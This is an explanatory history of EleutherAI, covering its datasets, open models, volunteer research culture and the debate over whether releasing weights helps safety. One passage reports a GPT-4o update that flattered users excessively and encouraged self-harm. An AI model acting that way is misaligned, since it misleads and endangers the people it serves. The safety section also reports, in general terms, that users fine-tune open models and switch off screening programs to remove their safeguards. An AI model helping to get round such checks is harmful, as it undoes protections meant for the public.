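# EleutherAI's influence on open interpretability research and new AI safety organizations

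## What was EleutherAI, and why was it founded?

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that builds and studies language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and releases its work for free. It began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, where volunteers wanted to rebuild GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a paper but did not let anyone download. Within two years they had released a large training dataset and several models whose inner workings outside researchers could study. Some of the volunteers then left to start other organizations, including the AI safety company Conjecture, and in 2023 those who stayed turned the group into an institute.

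### Why outsiders could not study GPT-3

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Developers train one by running huge amounts of text through a neural network, which is essentially a very long calculation with adjustable numbers. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly so that the model would have given a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and they store whatever the model has learned from its training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

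A model has open weights if its developer has published its weights. Anyone with strong enough hardware can then run the model, retrain it or trace its computations from layer to layer. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code as well, and gives EleutherAI's later Pythia series as an example.

Two fields of research, alignment and interpretability, recur in EleutherAI's history. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Interpretability research explains a model's behavior by examining its internal computations. It uses activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for a given piece of text, which outsiders cannot compute without the model's weights.

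OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. By July, according to *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, the company was "drip-feeding" access to selected people who had requested it, who sent text to OpenAI's servers and got text back. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement partly because of misuse, since it could widen access gradually but nobody can adjust access to a model after it is published. In September OpenAI (2020) reported tens of thousands of applications and a deal to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. A researcher with an account could test what GPT-3 wrote but could not examine how the model produced it.

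OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2 was open, but its largest version had only 1.5 billion parameters. EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* argued that small models could not substitute for large ones. Some abilities worth studying, such as improving at a task after seeing a few examples of it, become noticeable only in large models, so safety researchers needed a large model whose internals they could examine.

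### A joke on someone else's server

EleutherAI began as a joke, according to its retrospective on its first year. Connor Leahy, who had already worked on a version of GPT-2, saw a paper that made training much larger models look almost feasible, and suggested the idea on Shawn Presser's Discord server. Another member replied "this but unironically". Leahy still had access to many TPUs, Google's machine learning chips, through a Google program that lends them to researchers. After filling up the text AI channels on Presser's server, Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black opened their own server, called LibreAI. They soon renamed it EleutherAI, after *eleutheria*, the Greek word for liberty. They say they did not expect to get very far, but had nothing better to do at the height of the pandemic.

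Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the group's early members as mainly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other disciplines, who ran almost all of their projects in open chat channels. They needed training code, computing power and text, but had none of the three in the right form. They struggled with the code because using Google's TPUs required Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure software library. They also had to collect the text themselves, since OpenAI had released neither GPT-3's training data nor much detail about it.

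### The Pile

That collecting produced the Pile, which was released with a paper on New Year's Day 2021. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. Most large training sets of the time relied on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages of very uneven quality. The Pile includes a filtered portion of Common Crawl, but it makes up only 18 percent of the mixture. Much of the rest is specialized text, such as biomedical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, mathematics problems, philosophy articles and chat logs. Gao and colleagues repeated the sources they thought especially good, so one full pass through the Pile includes English Wikipedia three times and the Common Crawl pages once.

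To check that the mixture helped, Gao and colleagues trained three identical 1.3-billion-parameter models, one on the Pile, one on raw Common Crawl, and one on CC-100, a filtered web dataset. Each training sample was about 40 GB. On WikiText, which tests how well a model predicts real text, the Pile model scored 5.59, against 8.27 for CC-100 and 11.75 for raw Common Crawl (lower is better). On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the Pile and CC-100 models scored almost the same, at 50.1 and 49.7 percent. The Pile model's lead on WikiText is probably due partly to familiarity, since WikiText and part of the Pile both come from Wikipedia, although they removed overlapping passages before training. Their firmer finding is that the Pile model did far better on academic writing and code, which are scarce in ordinary web scrapes.

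The Pile's sources also carried a legal risk, which Gao and colleagues documented at the time. About 12 percent of the mixture was Books3, a copy of the books on Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Another source was YouTube subtitles, which the volunteers had gathered with an unofficial tool. In a table of consent, Gao and colleagues marked Books3, the subtitles and three more of the 22 sources as permitted neither by their authors nor by a website's terms of service. They argued that the use was still fair under US copyright law because it was non-commercial and served a purpose very different from the original one.

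### Four models in eleven months

The day after the Pile came out, the volunteers announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would supply graphics processors (GPUs) for a model of GPT-3's size. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, make a compressed version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side paid the other. Phang and colleagues later thanked other donors: Google's TPU program, Stability AI, Lambda Labs, The Eye and the investor Nat Friedman.

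While they waited for CoreWeave's hardware, the volunteers used their TPUs to train two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They regarded these as practice and left the weights on their hard drives for months before releasing them on March 21, 2021. They were surprised when *Wired* ran an article and downloads passed 100,000. According to EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, GPT-Neo was also the first large language model whose creators had published its training data, so researchers could compare the model's output with that data.

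GPT-J-6B followed in June 2021, again trained on spare TPUs but with new and simpler code. It had 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The next model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters and took longer, partly because of a worldwide shortage of GPUs. EleutherAI trained it on 96 of CoreWeave's GPUs and released it in February 2022 (Black, Biderman and colleagues, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022). It also published checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model saved every 1,000 steps over the 150,000 steps of training, for people who wanted to study how abilities develop. The finished model could run on two high-end consumer graphics cards. It did better than a 13-billion-parameter open model from Meta's FairSeq family on 22 of 32 tests and worse on four.

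Members have often called these the largest open models of their day. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who joined in the first summer and now runs the institute, told the US Senate's AI Insight Forum that three of them had each been "the largest open source language model in the world" (Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*). That is true only with qualifiers like those used by Phang and colleagues, who write that each was the largest publicly available *decoder-only English* model when it came out. "Decoder-only" means built like GPT-3, to continue a text from left to right, and excludes models such as Google's T5 that have a separate part for reading the input. "English" excludes PanGu-α, a 13-billion-parameter Chinese model also from 2021.

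EleutherAI's first two releases were the largest public models only if Megatron-11B is excluded. It was public before GPT-Neo and had four times as many parameters. Phang and colleagues excluded it because it did worse than much smaller models, and Black and colleagues could not get its published code to run. These seem fair reasons to exclude it, but they make "largest" depend on both parameter count and a judgment about which models worked.

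The claim for GPT-NeoX-20B is stronger. Phang and colleagues call it the largest public English model of any type, and Black and colleagues call it the largest public dense model, in any language, that generates text the way GPT-3 does. A dense model uses every parameter for every prediction, while some other designs use only a fraction at a time and can add parameters without a matching increase in computation. GPT-NeoX-20B was still much smaller than the largest company models. It had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, and by the time Black and colleagues wrote their paper, private dense models had passed 500 billion.

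### Was safety really the motive?

In its first-year retrospective, EleutherAI wrote, "Safety research was always a primary motivation for our work". The argument was that companies that sell models have reasons to play down the risks, and that outsiders with their own models could look for problems. People inside and outside EleutherAI argued for a long time about whether releasing models was good for safety.

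This statement of motive was written a year after the founding, so it is weak evidence by itself, but an earlier document supports it. The Pile paper, from six months after the founding, has a section on the worry that better datasets would bring powerful AI sooner, before anyone knows how to align it. Volunteers with no interest in safety would be unlikely to raise that worry. Gao and colleagues accepted that the Pile might have this effect, but argued that halting the technology was close to impossible and that people can only solve alignment by building and testing systems.

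But after a year, the group's members counted only one contribution to the alignment field, a forum post on what the growth of models meant for safety, alongside a dataset and three models. In late 2022, Phang and colleagues still described the interpretability work as unpublished. Many people also joined for reasons other than safety. Shivanshu Purohit, later one of the institute's leaders, recalled being annoyed at not having access to GPT-3 and starting to think about AI safety only after joining. It seems most likely that the founders cared about safety from the start, that they also had a lot of fun building large models, and that they built the models first because the research they had in mind depended on them.

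### From evening work to an institute

By 2022 the volunteer model was under strain. Phang and colleagues reported that members would start a project with enthusiasm, then drift away or deliver their part late or not at all. Many core members had taken jobs elsewhere or founded companies. Leahy and Black stepped down as leaders to work on Conjecture.

In early 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit research institute, funded by donations and grants. It said the biggest obstacle to its work was that most contributors could not keep up a forty-hour job and do "cutting-edge AI research on the side". More than twenty regulars could now do research full-time. Biderman, Purohit and Curtis Huebner would run the institute, with guidance from a board that included Leahy and the computer scientist Colin Raffel. The Discord server would stay open to everyone.

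The announcement also marked a change of purpose. In 2020 the volunteers trained models because they had no other way to get them. By 2023 other groups were releasing large models, and EleutherAI's researchers could turn to the work they had wanted models for, which was interpretability, alignment and the study of how models change during training.

In late 2026 the institute has 15 full- and part-time staff, and a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators work alongside them. Biderman is executive director; EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists neither Huebner nor Purohit. EleutherAI sorts its current work into three areas:

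- **Open source AI:** training data, training software and models that come with their checkpoints.
- **Science:** how models learn, how their internal structures develop and how to evaluate them, along with tools for fields such as mathematics and protein research.
- **Safety:** safeguards for open-weight models that survive further training by whoever downloads them, and studies of faults such as deception and sycophancy.

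It also runs a yearly mentored research program and, with the safety organization FAR.AI, an accelerator for work on making open-weight models safer during their initial training. By its own count, its models have been downloaded over 100 million times and its research has led to more than 200 papers.

### The copyright disputes and the Common Pile

As other developers adopted the Pile, rights holders objected to the books in it. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* reports that the dataset went offline under their pressure. Authors and publishers were also suing AI companies over training data. Biderman told the Senate forum that every month another organization said it would like to publish more about its models but did not dare to while the law was unclear. The developers who were most open about their data were the easiest to accuse,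 because anyone could see what was in a published dataset.

EleutherAI responded with a new dataset that rights holders would have less reason to attack. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all either in the public domain or under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. It was a joint project, and nine of the paper's 27 authors listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. The dataset replaces Books3 with books whose copyright has expired, and scraped subtitles with transcripts of 1.1 million videos from some 2,000 YouTube channels. The team picked these channels by hand because they publish original material under an open license.

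Kandpal and colleagues had to pick sources by hand because license labels on the internet are often wrong. People repost copyrighted work under free licenses they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this license laundering, and they dropped several well-known sources because of it. For web pages, they searched Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the license covered everything. They concede that some mislabeled text has probably slipped through, and that an author who chose an open license years ago may never have considered AI training.

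To test whether a model could do well on openly licensed text alone, Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma v0.1-1T, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens from a filtered version of the Common Pile. It beat models of the same size and training budget that had learned from unlicensed text on more than half of the benchmarks. It was strong on factual knowledge and code but weak on everyday common sense, perhaps because few people openly license their personal blogs or hobby pages. A second model, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Meta's Llama 2, though some sources had to be repeated up to 16 times to reach that number. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, was better than either Comma model on most tests. Openly licensed text was good enough to match models from 2023, and the next difficulty is finding more of it.

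## How did newcomers without credentials learn research on its Discord server?

Several of EleutherAI's early volunteers, most of whom came from outside academic machine learning, say they learned research by reading discussions on the Discord server and then taking on a small job, such as cleaning data or fixing a website. Some became authors of research write-ups within months. But most of the people whose stories are known could already program. In 2025 EleutherAI set up a separate mentoring program because the server had no real way to bring in beginners.

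### How a project came together

In 2022 Phang and colleagues wrote a workshop paper about how the server worked. It had no formal membership: anyone could join, and people were members if they considered themselves members. Administrators and moderators had a few private channels, and all the others were open to everyone. Phang and colleagues call this convention "public by default". Members started projects themselves, without a manager to assign them, and a typical project went like this:

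1. A member had an idea, usually after reading a new paper or while working on an earlier project.
2. The member tried it out alone in a small experiment.
3. If the idea gained momentum, the member recruited volunteers on the server.
4. Once the group knew what it wanted to do, it could ask for some of EleutherAI's shared computing power.
5. The project might get its own channel for technical discussion, which anyone could read.
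6. When the project was finished, EleutherAI announced it to the whole server.

Newcomers could work on existing projects before proposing their own, and the project channels made this easier. People outside a project dropped in to see how it was going, and some stayed to help with a bug or suggest an experiment. Phang and colleagues compare the server to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen to people work.

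Members planned their research and discussed almost all of it in text that anyone could search later. The few regular voice calls were for reading groups and casual chat. A newcomer in another time zone could read back through months of a project and see which experiments the group had chosen and what it did when they failed, most of which published papers leave out. Phang and colleagues think Discord's association with gaming also helped, by keeping the tone light and making researchers more willing to mention negative results and half-supported guesses.

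The volunteers were sometimes more open than they needed to be. When they began training GPT-NeoX-20B in late 2021, they put the live training charts on a public website without telling anyone, to see who would notice. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, which covers mid-2021 to the end of 2022, the first person to notice was apparently an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, and everyone ignored them.

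The server also hosted study groups. Its interpretability reading group invited researchers to present their new papers, and another group worked through a modified version of an introductory alignment course by the researcher Richard Ngo.

### A worked example: rotary embeddings

In spring 2021, a group of members tested a new way to represent each token's position in a text within a language model. GPT-3 and similar models compare tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each pair of tokens, the model computes the dot product of a "query" vector for the first and a "key" vector for the second. The larger the dot product, the more the second token affects how the model processes the first. This calculation ignores word order, so designers have to add that information. GPT-3 uses a learned vector for each position in the text, and Google's T5 uses learned adjustments for the distance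 between two tokens.

Jianlin Su proposed a method that needs neither. It treats each pair of neighboring coordinates in a vector as one complex number, which can be pictured as an arrow on a flat surface. If the query is q and its token is at position m, the method multiplies q by e^(imθ), which turns the arrow by the angle mθ without changing its length. It turns the key k, at position n, by nθ. The dot product of the two arrows is then the real part of

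q · k̄ · e^(i(m−n)θ)

where k̄ is the complex conjugate of k. The positions m and n appear only as the difference m − n, so attention depends on how far apart two tokens are and not on where they stand in the text. Each pair of coordinates turns at its own rate θ.

Su had published the idea in a series of Chinese blog posts. It was already popular among some language researchers in China, and EleutherAI wrote *Rotary Embeddings* to bring it to a wider audience. Many members had first asked how it differed from an older method based on sines and cosines. The older method adds a term to each coordinate separately, while Su's multiplies coordinates in pairs. The members then added rotary embeddings to four codebases and compared them with the methods used in GPT-3 and T5. The numbers below are losses on text the models had not trained on, and lower is better.

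| Method | 125-million-parameter models, web text | 1.4-billion-parameter models, the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, as in GPT-3 | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| Learned distances, as in T5 | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

The larger rotary model also learned about 30 percent faster than the one with learned positions, and 10 to 20 percent faster than the one built like T5. The extra calculations reduced speed by only 1 to 3 percent. The training runs were short, with about 8 billion tokens for the larger models, and the post gives one result per method with no estimate of variation between runs. But rotary embeddings performed better at both sizes, which used different code and text, and that is good evidence from a group working in its spare time.

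EleutherAI published the post on April 20, 2021, and its next large models used the method. Black and colleagues chose it for GPT-NeoX-20B because of their "positive prior experiences". As in GPT-J, they applied it to only the first quarter of each vector's coordinates, because their small experiments suggested that this was the best compromise between quality and speed.

The post ends with two citations for readers to use, one to Su and his co-authors for the method and one to eight EleutherAI members for the post. The eight are listed alphabetically, so a reader cannot tell who started the project or ran which test. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper names three lead authors, lists the others alphabetically, and has an appendix on what each person did. It also thanks seven people who had worked on the group's software for testing models, all of whom are listed as authors of that software.

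One of the eight was Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate. In July 2021 he wrote in EleutherAI's first-year retrospective that he had been a "lurker", someone who reads without posting, and had decided "slightly over five months ago" that it could not hurt to stick around. He was a co-author of the rotary post within about three months of arriving, and a year after he arrived he was one of the three lead authors of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. His is the best-documented case of a newcomer rising quickly, because the dates and author lists are public.

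### What members said about learning there

Phang and colleagues say they have seen people with little background in computer science and no knowledge of research become core contributors, or even lead projects, "within a matter of weeks". They call this anecdotal and do not name anyone.

The accounts in the first-year retrospective fit the general pattern of watching first and then taking on necessary work. Laurence Golding, a web developer, was bored when he joined through a Reddit post, and spent the next month scraping and processing data for research papers. Golding was surprised by how much drudgery the papers required. The Pile paper lists Golding as its fourth author. Janko Prester, who designed and built websites, got involved because machine learning engineers disliked JavaScript but needed it. Shivanshu Purohit watched from a distance before joining, and later found a first stable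 job partly through friends from the server.

EleutherAI also published lists of tasks for volunteers. An early recruiting page, *Get Involved*, sorts them by skill: data processing, software, web design, biology, linguistics and mathematics. Volunteers could write scripts to load datasets for the testing software, or pick a problem from the list of open ones in the GPT-NeoX code. The page warns that most of the work required deep learning skills and that there were "many more beginners than beginner-friendly tasks".

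Later accounts describe similar routes. In 2023 Mohammad Aflah Khan, a final-year undergraduate in Delhi, told EleutherAI that Khan's involvement had started with a tweet about the Pythia models, which were useful for another research project. Khan then found a request in Pythia's public code repository for help testing the models for bias. This led to Khan's first contribution, and Khan became one of the Pythia paper's 13 authors. Khan already had relevant experience, though, from working on hate speech and bias in a university lab and completing a Google program for open-source programmers.

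In the second retrospective, Wes Brown described coming to machine learning from high-performance computing. Brown had run GPT-Neo on a small Nvidia computer while looking for storytelling software, and later helped set up the network that connected the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B. Another member, who goes by Orz, had been looking for an open-source version of GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant. Orz had only used much older language-processing methods and ended up taking part in current research.

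A friend told Nora Belrose about the research in one of the public channels. She took over a project on reading a model's predictions at its intermediate layers. The project had stalled after one of its three developers started a company and the others got busy. In most labs, an outsider would not have known that the project existed or needed someone.

### Whose stories are missing

EleutherAI and its members collected most of these accounts from people who had stayed. Nobody seems to have counted those who joined and left. When Biderman announced the new institute on Reddit in early 2023, one commenter found the server "intimidatingly huge", with more than 20,000 members and 3,000 online. In late 2026, EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 monthly active members and more than 150 community researchers. Only a very small share of those who joined can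 have become researchers there, though many people join a server just to read. The figures do not give a dropout rate, because they are years apart and count different things.

The 2025 forum post *On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people* describes some ways newcomers to these labs get lost. Some decide that all the projects are too difficult and leave, although they could have been useful after a week. Others are too embarrassed to ask for help, or join and never say anything. Members also abandon many projects early, so a newcomer may join one that is about to end. The post recommends that people who want to help already be able to use standard machine learning tools, and that those who want to lead a paper be able to reproduce a published one.

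Many members had no research degree, publications or lab job, but they did have technical skills. Of the eight people besides the founders who wrote reflections for the first-year retrospective, six gave a technical occupation and two were students, including a PhD student at New York University. Kyle O'Brien, who also co-wrote the Pythia paper, started doing research on nights and weekends and had spent five years as an engineer at Microsoft, according to ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*. The server was probably very good at turning programmers into researchers, but there is much less evidence that it could teach people who started with no programming or research skills.

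Some people who wanted more help went elsewhere. *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects* announced a new server for people who had failed to get into AI Safety Camp, a program that organizes research teams. When a reader asked why the organizers did not use EleutherAI's interpretability channels, they replied that EleutherAI's server was good for keeping up with the field but not for running small projects, and that it did not welcome beginner questions.

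EleutherAI's members could still be encouraging. On Reddit, a machine learning beginner asked whether they could help, and Biderman answered, "Definitely!" Hallahan told the commenter who felt intimidated that nobody expected contributors to give up huge amounts of time. But another user pointed out that people who wanted something to happen had to lead it themselves or follow someone already leading.

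### Unpaid work and borrowed ideas

The openness that helped newcomers also made projects hard to run. According to the second retrospective, many volunteers drifted away because large research projects involve a lot of boring work, which people won't do against their wishes unless they are paid. EleutherAI was also asking volunteers to keep working for free after teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and the better it trained them, the more easily they could find paid work elsewhere.

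This became a serious problem when several leaders left in 2022. The remaining active members worked mostly on projects other groups were organizing, and more people followed because they wanted to be where the activity was. At times, members wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

Biderman concluded that people had to see research happening on the server again. She opened a public channel for her Pythia project, persuaded two experienced researchers, Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson, to run projects there, and helped core contributors find money to work part-time. According to the second retrospective, even people who never joined a project came to be around those who did. Newcomers could learn by watching only if experienced people kept working in front of them, and those people needed an income.

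Working in public also made it easy for others to take ideas. Someone could read about an unfinished result, publish it first and give EleutherAI's members no credit, which Phang and colleagues call scooping. A company or a rich university group could do this quickly because it had more staff and computing power. The members responded by writing up findings on their blog and by citing their own tweets in papers, including one by Biderman about rotary embeddings. They admit that this did not always work, but they decided that the benefits of openness made scooping acceptable. The paper does not report how often scooping happened, so it is hard to judge how much members lost by it. They also worried that some discussions might contain dangerous information, and they relied on community norms because nobody could review every message.

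### Was EleutherAI really unusual?

Phang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, EleutherAI was the only major research lab in the world that worked mainly in public. They compare it with three other groups that were open in some ways:

- BigScience, the international collaboration behind the BLOOM language model, organized its work on an invitation-only Slack. People outside the project could not read the discussions.
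- LAION, which is known for its datasets of images and captions, had a public Discord server. But it made heavy use of private threads, and much of its research took place on a second, private server until it was ready to show.
- ML Collective concentrated on building a community and training researchers. Phang and colleagues regard it more as a way for people to find collaborators than as a lab.

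They add that none of the three was as involved in AI safety as EleutherAI. LAION had released a filter for sexual images and BigScience had put restrictions in its license, but neither paid much attention to alignment.

EleutherAI's own members made this comparison, and "major" is a loose qualifier. But the differences they describe are specific, and they explain why a stranger could follow an unfinished project more easily at EleutherAI than at BigScience or LAION. It is less clear that EleutherAI was the best place for a beginner. Of these groups, only ML Collective had research training as part of its mission, and the members excluded it from the comparison because it was not quite a lab.

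Some contributors came to EleutherAI through BigScience, a project with a closed Slack, rather than through open channels. Biderman and another member took part in BigScience in 2022 and met Hailey Schoelkopf, Lintang Sutawika and Colin Raffel there. All three became prominent contributors to EleutherAI, and Schoelkopf did much of the work on Pythia. Schoelkopf later wrote of having been in the right place at the right time, among people who shared their knowledge with anyone willing to learn.

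### The summer program

In 2022, Phang and colleagues wrote that newcomers could catch up on a project and contribute "with minimal friction". By 2025, many people with no research experience were joining the server and offering to help, and members talking in the off-topic channel noticed that there was no procedure for taking them in. They decided to organize an event, which became the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR).

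In July 2025, EleutherAI invited "entry-level researchers" to apply for its *Summer of Open Science*, which would run through August. The organizers had no budget and expected about 100 applications. They received more than 500 in two weeks, according to EleutherAI's retrospective, and accepted 142 people after what it calls "a somewhat chaotic review process". Researchers from EleutherAI, Cohere, Apart and other organizations offered 12 projects. Two of these stopped after the first week, and 99 participants were still active at the end.

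The organizers found this 70 percent retention rate surprisingly good. Unlike the members' stories from earlier years, the figure accounts for the people who left. It cannot be applied to the whole server, though, because the organizers had already turned down more than 350 applicants, and a month is a short time to stay motivated.

Some participants kept working on their projects for months afterwards. By May 2026 conference workshops had accepted at least four papers, on continuing piano pieces, compressing audio for language models, reducing false statements by language models, and models' difficulty with spatial relations in images. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conferences, but these were the first publications for most of the participants involved. Other projects produced a Python package and a website. One participant, a physicist, went on to a fellowship at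 MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers. The physicist thought SOAR had made the difference between looking like an aspiring AI researcher and looking like a "physicist bandwagoning to AI".

The second edition ran for five weeks in 2026. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* lists 16 projects with room for a total of 26 to 71 people, but doesn't give the number who took part. If the organizers kept to each project's range, the program was at most half as large as in 2025, with no more than ten people per project and often only one or two. Each participant would then have had much more of a mentor's time. By late 2026, the second edition had produced three workshop papers, two of them about astronomy.

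Anyone may apply to SOAR, and one of its main aims is to give people outside academia their first research experience. But mentors choose applicants based on their ability to contribute to a particular project. In 14 of the 16 project descriptions for 2026, mentors ask for experience with Python, and in many they also ask for PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. Projects took between 6 and 30 hours a week, and participants receive credit on any publication.

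One of the smaller projects was a good exercise for a beginner. Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI wanted one or two people to repeat an experiment on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts. Two studies had disagreed about whether these networks find the same parts when training starts from different random numbers. The participants would train several autoencoders on a small Pythia model, measure in more than one way how much their parts overlapped, and write a blog post on the results. Paulo asked for knowledge of Python and PyTorch but not for experience with sparse autoencoders.

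For the rest of the year, EleutherAI asks people who want to learn about AI research to "primarily observe" on its server, since the discussion there is for researchers. Its early recruiting page had already warned about too many beginners. EleutherAI still does not distinguish much between employees, volunteers and outside collaborators on the server, and in its *Eleuther FAQ* it invites newcomers to introduce themselves or write to the leader of a project that interests them. It sends people who need to learn the basics to other Discord servers, such as the one for the online course fast.ai.

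## Did releasing models help or harm safety?

EleutherAI's early releases probably did safety more good than harm, mainly because the models were too weak to be very dangerous. The releases gave outside researchers something to examine, and the best-known misuse was a bot that wrote hateful posts on a forum already full of them. But this argument weakens as models become more capable. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested leaving dangerous subjects out of a model's training text as a partial solution.

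### The argument for release

In *Why release a large language model*, published in 2021, EleutherAI argued that building and releasing a model like GPT-3 would be good for society on balance, because it would lead to more safety research. The argument has three main premises:

1. Others would build such models anyway.
2. Safety researchers need access to a large model's weights.
3. Models that stay behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, are not dangerous enough to keep private.

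To support the first premise, the volunteers estimated that OpenAI had done more than 99 percent of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper. The paper showed how simple the design was, so anyone with enough money could copy it. The volunteers listed six large models that other groups had already built. Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing machine-made content would keep getting cheaper "whether we release a model or not".

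They were right that others would build such models, but several of the six models, including Microsoft's Turing-NLG, were private, so hobbyists could not download them. Meta and BigScience each published a large model in 2022, BigScience with help from members of EleutherAI. The public probably got large models a year or so earlier because of EleutherAI.

The volunteers also guessed that the most dangerous 1 percent of actors cause more than 99 percent of the damage, and that nobody could keep the technology from them. This guess matters because the models EleutherAI released to help researchers who could not afford to train their own also help people with bad intentions who could not afford to either. Release does little harm if those people cause little damage, but the volunteers gave no evidence that the damage would be small.

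The second premise is clearly true of interpretability, which works with a model's activations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety work on a model close to the frontier. But a developer can give the weights only to researchers, by asking applicants who they are and what they want the model for. This screening would probably have turned away many of the volunteers on EleutherAI's server, who had no university or company behind them, and that seems the best reason for releasing a model to everyone.

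The third premise was true at the time. When EleutherAI released GPT-J, it noted that the model performed about as well as Curie, which OpenAI already offered through its paid service. The volunteers reasoned that GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over, so models of that size could not be "world-endingly dangerous". That reasoning does not cover smaller harms such as spam or harassment, and it becomes less reassuring as the most advanced models improve. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, whose developers say they are approaching their own thresholds for serious risk.

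EleutherAI also called language models a "Photoshop for text" and argued that society should deal with disinformation as it had dealt with edited photographs, by studying fakes and developing countermeasures. The volunteers argued that companies lost little by putting their models behind a paid service, and could then claim to have done something for safety while cheap troll farms carried on. That may be fair criticism of the companies, but the weakness of their safeguard doesn't show that releasing models is safe.

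### Did EleutherAI want to publish everything?

The 2021 argument did not extend to models of unprecedented size. The volunteers would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, for example, because no one could know what it might do.

Leahy repeated this in 2022, when someone asked why Conjecture would keep its work private by default after EleutherAI had been so open. Leahy replied that EleutherAI "never actually had a policy of always releasing everything" and had always tried to weigh the pros and cons of each publication. It would not release a model larger or more capable than any before it. Leahy also admitted that a public community had struggled to handle ideas that might be dangerous to spread.

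EleutherAI had written much the same thing a year earlier, so this was not an excuse invented for Conjecture. Leahy had kept a copy of GPT-2 private in 2019 after safety researchers argued that releasing it would set a bad precedent. But EleutherAI never trained an unprecedented model, so it never had to act on its promise about such models.

### Three objections

The simplest objection is that nobody can take a release back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because people would keep their copies even if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

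Releasing a model also spreads skills and attracts attention. EleutherAI published its training code along with its models, and taught volunteers who later took jobs elsewhere. The volunteers cited their success as proof that almost anyone could build a large model, but that success also gave the idea to people who had not thought of trying. It is hard to say how much this sped up AI development. Frontier companies already had larger models, so they probably learned little from the weights, while smaller developers had more to gain from the code and data.

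Finally, users can remove whatever safeguards a developer adds. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs a model can switch off a separate program that screens its answers. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of text. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. In the worst documented harm, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. GPT-J was a plain text predictor with no such safeguards, so its users only had to choose what to train it on.

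### GPT-4chan

On June 3, 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a video about his model GPT-4chan. Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J on several years of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. He then let bots running the model post on the board without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI. Some users were confused at first, but the number of posts soon exposed the bots.

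Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where anyone could try or download it. The AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner objected that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Kilcher, who later called the project a prank, asked for one concrete example of harm that someone could not have caused with GPT-2 or GPT-J. One critic compared this request to a polluter asking to see the particular case of lung cancer the pollution had caused. Others defended Kilcher. One thought researchers must be free to train such models for academic purposes, and another was glad the episode had started a conversation.

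Fortune (2022) reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it. Kilcher had contacted the company before releasing the model, according to a Hugging Face employee, but the company did not yet have a way to restrict downloads. It hurriedly added one, then disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

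The computer scientist Percy Liang and the philosopher Rob Reich, both at Stanford, circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's actions. Liang and Reich (2022) could imagine good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but saw none for releasing a disguised bot on a forum. By July 5 the statement had 360 signatories, including Colin Raffel, who later joined EleutherAI's board. The statement's complaint is about how Kilcher used the model, and it does not mention EleutherAI or GPT-J.

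Kilcher pointed to one research finding, that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient argued that this meant little, because all the models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could improve by forgetting things and answering more randomly.

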